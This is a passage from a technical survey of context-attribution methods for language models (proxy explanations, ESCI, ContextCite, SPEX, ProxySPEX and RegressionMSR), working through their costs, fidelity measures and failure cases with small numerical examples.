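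The target's price also affects the result. At the prices Liu, Yu and colleagues list, GPT-4o costs about 36 times as much per input token as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but GPT-4o mini costs only about twice as much. The average ratio for GPT-4o mini on film reviews was 2.5 when the proxies ran through an API.

In the published abstract, Liu, Yu and colleagues report that proxy explanations cost 9.5% as much as the target's own, compared with 11% in the preprint. Both figures are close to the results for the best local proxies. Averaged over the three tasks in the table, the best local proxy cost about 11% as much as GPT-4o's own LIME explanations, while proxies behind an API averaged 19%.

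### What a fidelity of 90% means

The abstract also reports that proxy explanations are over 90% as faithful as the target's own. This partly follows from the method, because the test rejects proxies below 90%. The more informative result is that every target had a suitable small model.

A proxy can also pass on a task's average but do poorly in some subjects. On the chemistry questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's own LIME explanations had a fidelity of 90.1%. Explanations from the 7-billion-parameter model reached 77.2% on the questions where the two models agreed, which is about 86% of the larger model's figure, compared with 92% on computer science questions. No proxy with 8 billion or fewer parameters reached 90% of the target's own fidelity on chemistry for any of the open targets with 14 to 72 billion parameters. A user who cares about chemistry should therefore test the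 proxy on chemistry questions instead of relying on a pass for MMLU as a whole.

A larger problem is that an explanation can have high fidelity but contain no information about individual words. If the target answers "negative" for nine out of ten altered versions of a review, an explanation that always predicts "negative" has 90% fidelity.

The results for film reviews suggest that this happens in practice. LIME explanations from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, predicted that model's labels 98.8% of the time, but GPT-4o's only 26.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's only 12.7%. The most likely explanation is that the small model gives almost every altered review the same label, while the two GPT models usually give the other one. If so, always predicting that other label would be right about 74% of the time for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

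For comparison, the best small proxy for GPT-4o mini had a fidelity of 90.6%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's own explanations reach about 92% for that model. If GPT-4o mini's own explanations do the same, the pass mark is 83%, and an explanation that ignored the words altogether would pass. Such an explanation would probably fail for GPT-4o, so the same test can be informative for one target and nearly useless for another.

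A simple control would be to measure the fidelity of the best constant prediction alongside the proxy's. Liu, Yu and colleagues have released the models' outputs for their altered prompts, so others could calculate this without paying for new queries. Comparing predicted probabilities instead of labels would also help, because deleting a word can change the probability a lot without changing the label.

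The pass mark is also easy to reach if the target's own explanation is poor. Kernel SHAP explanations of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews predicted its labels only 60.1% of the time. If that model were the target, a proxy would need a fidelity of just 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two labels. Setting an absolute minimum fidelity as well as the relative one would rule out such cases.

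### Shortening prompts and removing poisoned examples

Liu, Yu and colleagues also used the proxy explanations for two practical tasks and compared the results with random choices. These comparisons show more clearly how useful the explanations are, because an explanation with no information about the prompt should do no better than chance.

In the first, they used Kernel SHAP to rank the worked examples in GPT-4o's prompts. They removed the least important examples one after another for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original accuracy, and recorded the share they could remove. They repeated this 15 times for each dataset with different examples and questions. The averages over the eight tasks are:

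| Method of choosing examples | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Random | 45.9% |
| LLMLingua | 50.3% |
| AttnComp (based on attention) | 50.6% |
| Proxy explanations from a Qwen model | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o's own explanations | 60.5% |

The proxy explanations achieved 91.7% of the compression that GPT-4o's own explanations achieved. Random removal alone achieved 76%, so the proxy captured about 65% of the improvement GPT-4o's explanations made over random removal. This share ranged from about half on computer science questions to 86% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

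In the other task, they added harmful examples to the prompt with a method called ICLPoison until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%. They then removed every example with a negative attribution score. GPT-4o's accuracy recovered as follows:

| Dataset | GPT-4o's own explanations | Proxy explanations | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 94.2% | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 93.7% | 93.5% | 88.4% |
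| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 91.5% | 90.7% | 79.6% |

Here the proxy captured 93% to 97% of the improvement over random deletion. Removing poisoned examples is probably easier for a proxy than compression, because it requires only the sign of each score and the harmful examples have large effects. Compression requires ranking examples correctly when their effects may be small. The same proxy may therefore be good enough to find serious problems in a prompt but not to decide which of two minor examples matters more.

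These results don't show whether the small model would find the cause of a mistake in a long chain of reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues expect small and large models to agree less on tasks that need advanced reasoning. The method would then use the target more often and save less. The researchers suggest fine-tuning the small model to behave more like the target, but leave that to future work.

### Training a surrogate on a text-only model's responses

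Some APIs return text without probabilities, and a user may also need attributions for many prompts without paying for new queries each time. For such cases, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* proposes ESCI, a small network of about 181 million parameters that identifies which prompt sentences influenced a chosen sentence of the response. After training, ESCI makes no calls to the target model.

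Training starts with 20,000 prompts and the target's responses to them. From these, the researchers train an energy-based model, which gives each prompt–response pair a number called its energy. The number should be low if the two belong together and high if they don't. For a true pair (x, y) and a set of false pairs (x′, y′), training minimises

−log[h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′))], where h = exp(−energy/0.1).

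For example, if the true pair has an energy of 0.2 and a single false pair has 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Swapping the energies would raise the loss to about 3.05.

The choice of false pairs determines what the model learns. Some match a prompt with an answer written by a person or another language model, which teaches the model the target's style. Others combine part of one prompt with part of the response to another, which teaches it to look for links between particular sentences. In a test on GPT-4o mini's responses, the model had to pick the true source of a sentence over another passage on the same topic. It succeeded 57% of the time when trained with only the first kind of false pair, 84% with only the second, and 95% with both.

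The researchers then train ESCI's interpreter, the network that selects prompt sentences. For a chosen response sentence, it gives every prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. Training lowers the energy of the selected sentences paired with the response sentence, raises the energy of the sentences left out, and adds a small penalty for selecting too many. The researchers also occasionally send shortened prompts to the target and train the energy model on its new responses.

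Most of ESCI's training data therefore shows which sentences tend to occur together, not what happens when one is missing. The paper acknowledges that its attributions are observational, not causal. If a prompt contains a relevant fact that the target model can produce without the prompt, the energy model may select that fact even though removing it would not change the target's output.

### How the energy-based surrogate compares with LIME

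The researchers tested ESCI on prompts built from the WikiBio dataset, which list facts about a person and ask for a short biography. For each method, they ran the target once with only the selected sentences and once with those sentences removed, then calculated how much better the first run preserved the chosen response sentence. They used two measures of preservation. One was entailment, where a separate model judges whether the new text implies the sentence. The other was the sentence's log-probability, scaled so that 0 corresponds to an empty prompt and 1 to the full prompt.

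| Method | Entailment gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Entailment gap, Gemma 2 9B | Log-probability gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Log-probability gap, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Asking the target to explain itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
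| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

On entailment, ESCI came close to LIME without querying the target for each new prompt. The paper states that ESCI also outperformed the targets' explanations of themselves on this measure, but it did so only for Llama. Leave-one-out with access to Llama's probabilities had a gap of just 0.123, so ESCI and direct ablation barely differ on entailment.

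The log-probability results are much worse for ESCI. Given only the sentences ESCI selected, Llama recovered 66% of the log-probability that the full prompt adds, and it kept 53% when those sentences were removed. The figures for word matching were 92% and 20%. The researchers prefer entailment because log-probabilities favour exact wording and methods that use log-probabilities directly. This objection is fair for a task that mostly involves copying facts, but word matching doesn't use probabilities, and its lead suggests that ESCI often misses sentences that the target copied from.

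The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. Keeping two sentences out of fifteen usually preserves less of the response than removing two, so a random method that selects few sentences will almost always have a negative gap. Beating the random method is weak evidence unless both methods select the same number of sentences.

A direct comparison with leave-one-out scores is more informative. ESCI's top sentence had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores 58% of the time, compared with 43% for attention weights and 76% for a version of LIME that uses the target's probabilities. Word matching scored 99% against ESCI and 100% against every other method in this comparison, perhaps because it gives many sentences the same score. Ties may therefore inflate some of the results.

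The paper calculates that ESCI uses fewer total queries than LIME after 20 prompts, because training ESCI takes 20,000 queries and LIME uses 1,000 per prompt. That comparison assumes a version of LIME that uses unusually many queries. The prompts average about 15 sentences, so removing each sentence once takes about 15 queries per prompt, and ESCI would use fewer queries than this method only after roughly 1,300 prompts. If each removal had to be run five times because the responses vary randomly, the figure would be about 270 prompts.

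These figures leave out the 30 hours of training on two graphics cards and any extra queries with shortened prompts. The surrogates are also task-specific and handle at most 24 prompt sentences, so a user who changes the target model or the type of prompt would have to train them again.

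## Fitting a simple model to a sample of ablation runs

Fitting a surrogate requires runs of the target model, and the number depends on the kind of formula being fitted. ContextCite fits a linear formula and can work with as few as 32 runs per prompt, while ProxySPEX also captures interactions and can take thousands.

### ContextCite's linear formula

Cohen-Wang and colleagues begin by drawing random masks in which each segment has an even chance of staying. They run the target under each mask, record the probability p that it assigns to the original response, and convert p to log-odds, also called the logit:

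log(p / (1 − p)).

ContextCite converts the response's probability, p, to log-odds because a linear formula can predict values outside the range 0 to 1. For a long response, p is tiny and the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. For a short, near-certain answer, the two scales differ greatly. If removing a sentence lowers p from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-probability falls by only 0.009, but the log-odds fall by 2.3. ContextCite's scores should therefore be put on the same scale as leave-one-out scores before the two are compared.

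The surrogate's prediction for a mask is

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if segment i stays and 0 if it is removed. The weight wᵢ is the predicted rise in the log-odds from keeping segment i, and ContextCite uses it as the segment's attribution score. To find the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. In the version they use, from the software library scikit-learn, Lasso minimises

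(1/2m) Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|,

where m is the number of runs and y is the measured log-odds. The penalty makes many of the weights exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which follows ContextCite's procedure, sets λ to 0.01. With a large number of random masks, this value moves every weight about 0.04 closer to zero and eliminates any weight smaller than that.

Each run gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same runs can provide scores for each sentence by fitting a new set of weights for each.

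### Why sparsity reduces the number of runs

In the Antarctica example, the context has 98 sentences, so the formula has 99 unknowns, one weight per sentence plus b. With only 32 runs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and most of them predict new masks badly. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to give a unique solution.

Lasso needs fewer runs because it favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Suppose only two of the 98 sentences affect the response. There are 4,753 possible pairs, and 32 runs are usually enough to tell them apart. Each sentence is present in some runs and absent from others, and the chance that two particular sentences share the same pattern across all 32 is about one in 4 billion. A rough rule from compressed sensing is that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of segments that matter, but only with the logarithm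 of the total number of segments. Doubling the length of the prompt with irrelevant text therefore adds few runs.

Using Lasso assumes that each statement depends on only a few sentences in the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this held for news summaries and search-query answers written by Llama 3 8B, and Lasso accurately predicted the effects of held-out masks after a small number of runs. Scoring one statement at a time probably helps, because a whole summary draws on more of the text than any one of its sentences does. If a statement depended a little on each of 50 sentences, 32 runs would not be enough to find them all.

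### How well ContextCite did in tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with 32, 64, 128 and 256 runs, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). They applied it to Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They measured how far log-probability fell when they removed the top one, three or five sentences. They also measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares the predicted ranking of random masks with their actual ranking.

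With just 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and more runs improved it further. Attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed (k = 1), so ContextCite's advantage must come from removing several at once, where ignoring duplicates hurts leave-one-out.

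They also tried three practical uses:

- **Shortening the context.** Llama 3 8B answered questions more accurately when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences, between 2 and 16 of them on HotpotQA and between 8 and 128 on Natural Questions.
- **Checking answers.** The model was better at judging whether its own answer was correct when it saw only the top-ranked sentences instead of the full context.
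- **Finding planted instructions.** When someone had hidden a malicious instruction in the context and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

The last result is impressive, but a planted instruction is easy for a sparse linear formula to capture, since one sentence has a large effect regardless of the rest of the prompt.

Rankings from so few runs can also be unstable. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) applied ContextCite to long visual documents and found that the ranking of text blocks was only moderately stable between 64 and 128 runs. It therefore reports only totals over many documents. An auditor studying a single prompt can't average across documents, but could fit the surrogate twice on separate sets of masks and trust only the segments that rank highly both times.

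### Where a linear formula fails

The earlier example of a meeting day stated twice shows what a linear surrogate misses, and so does the variant in which the answer requires two different facts. This table compares the true values of f with the predictions of the best linear formula, fitted to all four masks without a penalty:

| Segments kept | Same fact twice: true f | Linear prediction | Two facts needed: true f | Linear prediction |
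|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| First only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both segments get a weight of 2 in each version, so the scores are the same for two facts that can replace each other as for two that are useless apart. For the duplicated fact, the formula predicts that removing one copy lowers f by 2, but removing it has no effect. For the two necessary facts, the formula also predicts that removing one lowers f by 2, but the true fall is 4.

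The weight of 2 is each segment's Banzhaf value, which an unpenalised linear fit to uniformly drawn masks estimates in general. Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores, but Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores agree only when the segments' effects are close to additive.

The linear formula has an R² of 67% in both versions of the example, and it fits worse as more segments interact. With three copies of a fact, or three facts that are all necessary, R² falls to 43%, and with five it falls to 16%.

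Real sentences can behave like this too. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". The praise comes from "never" and "fails" in combination, but methods that score each word separately give both words positive scores, as if each were praise on its own.

It is less clear how much this matters for finding evidence. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) tested attribution on 1,200 conditions in which several documents could substitute for one another. It measured the share of the information needed for the answer that appeared in the top-ranked documents. ContextCite raised this share by 0.105, compared with 0.134 for a version of leave-one-out that replaces a document instead of deleting it. Keyword matching did slightly worse than random ranking.

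Leave-one-out likely did well despite the duplicates partly because the measure rewards covering different facts. ContextCite gives credit to every copy of a fact, so copies can take up several of the top places. Real documents are also rarely perfect substitutes, so removing one may still make the model slightly less confident.

### Writing interactions as Fourier coefficients

To include interactions, a surrogate needs terms for groups of segments as well as for single ones. SPEX and ProxySPEX use the Fourier transform of f, which rewrites the function as a sum of one term for each possible group T:

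f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

The sum runs over every group T, including the empty one. The sign of a term is negative if S, the set of parts kept, contains an odd number of the members of T. The size of the coefficient F(T) measures how much the output depends on that odd-or-even pattern. With n parts, the coefficients are

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ f(S) × (−1)^|S∩T|,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S. For the duplicated fact, for example, the coefficient of the first copy alone is (0 − 4 + 4 − 4)/4 = −1. These are all the coefficients for the two examples:

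| Group T | Same fact twice | Two facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 1 |
| First segment | −1 | −1 |
| Second segment | −1 | −1 |
| Both segments | −1 | 1 |

Apart from the constant, the two cases differ only in the sign of the last coefficient. A linear surrogate leaves out that coefficient, so it can't distinguish them.

The coefficients can be converted into more familiar scores. A segment's Banzhaf value is −2 times its own coefficient, or 2 here. The interaction between two segments is 4 times the coefficient for the pair, or −4 for the duplicates and +4 for the two necessary facts.

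This form also shows how much accuracy a surrogate loses when it drops terms. If the remaining coefficients are exact, R² over all masks is the sum of their squares divided by the sum of the squares of all the original coefficients, with the constant term excluded from both sums. Keeping only the two single-segment terms gives an R² of 2/3, as before.

Kang and colleagues prefer to estimate Fourier coefficients rather than effects such as "all five of these words are present" because the errors stay small. Converting the Fourier coefficient for a group of five words into such an effect multiplies it by 32, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.32. They therefore convert the coefficients only after estimating them, and only if a user wants the other form.

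### SPEX

A prompt with 100 segments has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Kang and colleagues assume that few of them are large and that the large ones mostly belong to small groups of segments. SPEX uses masks designed to find these coefficients without testing every group.

SPEX first runs the target on 256 masks whose structure combines all the coefficients into 256 sums. Because few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then has to work out which group that coefficient belongs to.

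SPEX identifies the segments in each coefficient's group by repeating the runs with some segments switched, meaning kept where they were removed before and removed where they were kept. Switching segment 5 in every mask reverses the sign of each coefficient whose group contains segment 5 and leaves the others unchanged. Testing n segments one at a time would take n repetitions, so SPEX switches several at once, in patterns from an error-correcting code like those used to send data over noisy connections. About t × log₂(n) repetitions are then enough to identify a group of up to t segments, even if the measurements are slightly noisy.

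Kang and colleagues set t to 5 and repeat the whole procedure with three different sets of masks. The total is about

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n)

runs, or roughly 25,500 for 100 segments. SPEX can handle around 1,000 segments, while earlier methods for measuring interactions were limited to about 20.

On three datasets of film reviews and reading questions, SPEX predicted the target's output under random masks up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score segments separately. In one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

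Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. There was then no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

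In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) followed this up by replacing words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This confirms that SHAP's explanation was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the effect needs all four words, since changing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked as well.

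### How ProxySPEX fits trees

ProxySPEX estimates the same coefficients from far fewer runs because it also assumes hierarchy, which means that when a group of segments has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too.

The researcher runs the target model under random masks, drawn the same way as for ContextCite, and replaces the removed words with a placeholder token. Butler uses α × n × log₂(n) masks, with α between 2 and 8.

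The researcher fits gradient-boosted trees to the results of the ablation runs. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether sentence 12 is present. In boosting, each new tree predicts the error left by the earlier trees, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' predictions. Butler chooses the number of trees (between 500 and 5,000), their depth and the learning rate by cross-validation.

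A tree's Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly without running the target model again. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025) use this to calculate Shapley values in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, and Butler takes the extraction procedure from their work. The procedure starts at the ends of the branches and works back towards the root. Where the tree splits on segment i, let L be a group's coefficient from the branch where i is removed, and R the same group's coefficient from the branch where i stays. At that split, the group's coefficient is (L + R)/2, and the coefficient for the group with i added is (L − R)/2.

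For the duplicated fact, a tree could first test whether copy 1 is present and predict 4 if it is. If copy 1 is absent, the tree tests copy 2 and predicts 4 if that copy is present and 0 if not. The split on copy 2 gives a constant of (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and a coefficient of (0 − 4)/2 = −2 for copy 2. The branch where copy 1 is present has a constant of 4 and a coefficient of 0 for copy 2. Averaging the two branches gives a constant of (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and a coefficient of (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 for copy 2. Taking half the difference between them gives coefficients of (2 − 4)/2 = −1 for copy 1 and (−2 − 0)/2 = −1 for the pair. These match the coefficients calculated directly from f.

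A tree with d levels of questions can have up to about 4ᵈ coefficients, and there may be thousands of trees, so the researcher keeps only the largest coefficients. In Butler's tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 were enough to predict the output as well as the full set. A final regression on the original runs can then adjust the remaining coefficients, and ProxySPEX keeps the adjustment if it lowers the cross-validation error. The open-source library shapiq implements the same sequence of steps.

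### Evidence for the hierarchy assumption

To test the assumption, Butler defines the direct subset rate, which is an average over the k groups with the largest coefficients. For a group of three segments, the value averaged is the fraction of its three pairs that are also among those k groups.

Suppose the five largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {A}, {B}, {A, B} and {C, D}. The first four groups each have a fraction of 1 (the empty group does by convention). The last has a fraction of 0, because neither {C} nor {D} is on the list. The direct subset rate is 4/5, or 80%.

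Butler measured rates above 80% on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. The coefficients came from SPEX, which doesn't assume hierarchy, so the result isn't a by-product of fitting trees. But as the example shows, the rate can be 80% even when an interaction has no support from its parts. Single segments also raise the rate automatically if the empty group is on the list, so a function with hardly any interactions would score close to 100%.

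A more convincing measure of Butler's is the share of large coefficients whose groups can be built up one segment at a time, with each intermediate group also on the list. This share was nearly 100%. A stricter measure, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, fell somewhat as k increased but stayed high.

A bigger limitation is the choice of models. DistilBERT, a small text classifier, processed the reviews, and CLIP, which matches images with text, processed the captions. Neither model generates answers, so the evidence for hierarchy in large generative models is indirect. It comes from how well ProxySPEX predicts their outputs.

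### When hierarchy fails

Hierarchy holds for two necessary facts, even though they matter only together. Each fact has a coefficient of −1 in the table above, as large as the one for the pair. The average output is 2 when the first fact is present and 0 when it is absent, so splitting on that fact improves a tree's fit, and the tree can then find the second.

The assumption fails when neither segment has any effect on average. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions to swap "yes" and "no" in the answer. The model answers "yes" when both or neither are present, and "no" when only one is. Let f be 4 when the answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". The coefficient for the pair is then 2, and the coefficient for each single instruction is 0.

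A tree chooses each question by how much it reduces the prediction error. Asking about the first instruction doesn't reduce it, because the average output is 2 whether the instruction is present or not. In a prompt with 100 segments, the tree is no more likely to choose that instruction than an irrelevant sentence. Lasso would give both instructions a weight of zero, and their exact Shapley and Banzhaf values would also be zero. Leave-one-out, however, gives each a score of 4, using only three runs of the target.

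Butler confirmed the weakness with an artificial function made of ten random groups of five parts each, with no smaller groups. Boosted trees predicted this function poorly, but they clearly beat Lasso, random forests and small neural networks when it also included all the smaller groups.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation. If a function can be built up in steps from smaller groups of features, the number of samples needed to learn it with trees that choose one question at a time grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Otherwise, it grows exponentially. Searching over all possible tree structures would avoid this exponential growth, but is computationally infeasible.

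Exact cancellation is probably rare in ordinary prompts. A long chain of necessary facts is a more likely difficulty. If the answer requires five facts and f is 4 only when all are present, hierarchy holds perfectly, but every coefficient is only 0.125 in size. Only one random mask in 32 keeps all five facts. With ten facts, only one in 1,024 keeps them all, so even 5,300 runs would include about five masks under which the model can answer. Leave-one-out again finds each necessary fact, because it starts from the complete prompt.

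### Results on four datasets

Butler compared ProxySPEX with Lasso and SPEX on four datasets. The numbers of runs in this table follow from the formula with α = 8, the largest budget:

| Dataset | Target | Parts removed | Parts per input | Runs for ProxySPEX | Runs for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | Words | 256–512 | 16,384–36,864 | 257–513 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | Sentences | 64–128 | 3,072–7,168 | 65–129 |
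| DROP (questions requiring counting or arithmetic) | Llama | Words | 256–512 | 16,384–36,864 | 257–513 |
| MS-COCO (captioned images) | CLIP | Image patches and words | 60–85 | 2,835–4,358 | 61–86 |

The experiments used 20 film reviews and 50 inputs from each of the other datasets. The paper's main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix describes one with 3 billion. Either way, the experiments don't cover large models.

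On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso, measured by R² on held-out masks. The gap grew with the number of runs, because Lasso stopped improving once it had learned the separate effects. SPEX could compete with Lasso only with the larger numbers of runs. The size of the gain suggests that separate effects explain most of what a surrogate can predict on these tasks, so a linear formula is a reasonable place to start.

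ProxySPEX was also better at choosing which parts to remove. Butler used each surrogate to pick the r parts whose removal should change the target's output most, then removed them from the input. The sets chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by methods that ignore interactions. Suppose a prompt contains two copies of a fact and one other sentence with an independent effect of 1.5. If only one part can be removed, the best choice is the other sentence, because removing one copy still leaves the fact in the prompt. If two can be removed, the best choice is both copies. No single ranking of the parts gives the right answer in both cases. A linear formula with weights of 2 for each copy and 1.5 for the other sentence would wrongly remove a copy in the first case.

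ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness on film reviews and captioned images. It was only about 3 times faster with DistilBERT and 5 times faster with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. If SPEX spent nearly all its time running the target, then ProxySPEX spent around 70% of its time on other work with DistilBERT and half with CLIP. A much larger target would take longer to run, but the trees would take no longer to fit, so the speedup should approach a factor of ten.

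The resulting explanations can still be hard to use, because two hundred coefficients are too many to read and people rarely think in terms of the odd-or-even patterns they describe. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the tenfold saving but points out that complex logical interactions between words are still hard for researchers to interpret. Butler also acknowledges this.

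The coefficients describe the fitted trees, which may differ from the target model. Thies and colleagues make this objection and propose using the target model's own runs to correct the remaining error. They add that the time to extract the coefficients grows exponentially with tree depth, which forces ProxySPEX to discard terms and lose accuracy.

### What the saving means next to leave-one-out

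The tenfold saving is relative to SPEX, which is itself extremely expensive. These are the numbers of target runs for a prompt with 100 segments:

| Method | Runs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32–256 | Average effect of each segment |
| Leave-one-out | 101 | Exact effect of removing each segment from the full prompt |
| ProxySPEX, smallest budget (α = 2) | 1,329 | Effects of segments and groups |
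| Removing every segment and every pair | 5,051 | Exact effects of single and paired removals from the full prompt |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget (α = 8) | 5,315 | Effects of segments and groups |
| SPEX | About 25,500 | Effects of segments and groups |

At its largest budget, ProxySPEX takes about 53 times as many runs as leave-one-out, so it would make no sense to use it only to measure the effect of removing one segment. Its estimates of that effect would also be less reliable than those from direct ablation. A leave-one-out score depends on every coefficient whose group includes the segment, so their errors can add up. The random masks are also far from the full prompt, since they typically remove about half of it.

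Even for pairs, ProxySPEX has little advantage at this length. A researcher could remove every pair directly and measure the effects without fitting a model, using slightly fewer runs than ProxySPEX's largest budget. This would miss larger groups, though, such as three copies of the same fact, and it becomes impractical sooner as the text gets longer. With 500 segments, removing every segment and every pair takes 125,251 runs, while ProxySPEX takes about 35,900.

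ContextCite is the only one of these surrogates that can use less compute than leave-one-out. For 100 segments, its smallest sample takes about a third as many runs, and each run is shorter because deleting half the segments leaves about half the text.

A researcher who already has leave-one-out scores can make one more run, with all the segments removed, to get a rough idea of whether measuring interactions is worth the extra compute. If the effects are additive, the scores should add up to the difference between the full and empty prompts. That difference is 4 in both earlier examples, but the scores add up to 0 for the duplicated fact and 8 for the two necessary facts. Redundant and complementary segments in the same prompt can cancel out, so a match doesn't rule out interactions, but a large mismatch is a good reason to do more runs.

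## Correcting a proxy with the target model's own runs

A proxy's scores describe the proxy and reproduce its mistakes. A researcher who has some runs of the target model can use them to estimate how far off the scores are and add that correction to the scores.

### Splitting the target's scores into two parts

Let f be the target's value function and g the proxy's. Shapley and Banzhaf values weight every function's outputs in the same way, so for every segment

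value under f = value under g + value under (f − g).

Suppose segments A and B both state the day of a meeting, and C raises the log-probability of the answer by 1 on its own. A poor proxy has learned that A adds 4 and C adds 2, but it misses B altogether:

| Segments kept | Target f | Proxy g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A, B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
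| A, C | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| B, C | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A, B, C | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The proxy gives A, B and C values of 4, 0 and 2. In the last column, adding A changes nothing if B is absent and lowers the difference by 4 if B is present, so A's value there is −2. The values for B and C are 2 and −1. Adding the two sets of values gives 2, 2 and 1, which are the target's true values. (Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same in this example.)

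The identity holds for any proxy, even a bad one. But filling in the last column took all eight runs of the target, which would have given the true values without a proxy. The correction saves compute only if we can estimate it from a sample of masks.

### Estimating the difference from a sample

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) proposes a method called RegressionMSR. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, an existing technique that estimates every segment's value from the same set of runs. To estimate a segment's Banzhaf value from uniformly random masks, MSR adds up f over the runs that keep the segment, subtracts f for the runs that remove it, and multiplies the result by 2/m, where m is the number of runs.

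MSR's estimates get noisier as f gets further from zero, even if removing a segment barely changes f. In the example above, each run's contribution to the estimate for A has a variance of 58. Applying MSR to f − g instead lowers the variance to 10, even though the proxy ignores B. With 100 runs, the typical error falls from about 0.8 to 0.3. The problem is much worse with raw log-probabilities. If f stays near −50 for a long response, the variance is about 10,000, and even a proxy that always predicts −50 would remove most of it.

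RegressionMSR runs the target under m masks, fits a linear model or boosted trees to the results, and computes the fitted model's Shapley or Banzhaf values exactly. It then adds an MSR estimate of the difference:

estimate = value under g + (1/m) Σ (f(S) − g(S)) × w(S)

The weight w(S) is positive if the run keeps the segment and negative if the run removes it. For Banzhaf values with uniform masks, the weight is 2 or −2. For Shapley values, suppose the researcher picks the number of segments to keep, t, uniformly from 0 to n, and then picks t segments at random. The weight is then (n + 1)/t for a kept segment and −(n + 1)/(n − t) for a removed one.

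Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight tabular datasets, with 40 runs per feature. Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method, had 3.4 times the squared error of the version with trees, and Kernel SHAP had 6.5 times. After taking square roots, the typical error was about 1.2% of the size of the true values for the version with trees, 2.1% for Leverage SHAP and 3.0% for Kernel SHAP, so Kernel SHAP was already accurate enough for many purposes. With only a few runs per feature, the trees did worse than Kernel SHAP.

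The results may not carry over to language models. For datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues explained a random forest, which boosted trees should imitate easily because it is also made of trees.

### Fitting and correcting with the same runs

The correction makes the estimate consistent, meaning it would be exact if the sample included every possible mask. This guarantee is weak for a prompt with 100 sentences, which has more than 10³⁰ masks.

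A more useful property is unbiasedness, meaning that the errors average to zero over repeated samples. The correction is unbiased only if it uses runs that were not used to fit the proxy. Trees have smaller errors on the runs they were fitted to than on new masks, so a correction based on those runs tends to be too small, and it would be zero if the proxy reproduced every sampled run perfectly.

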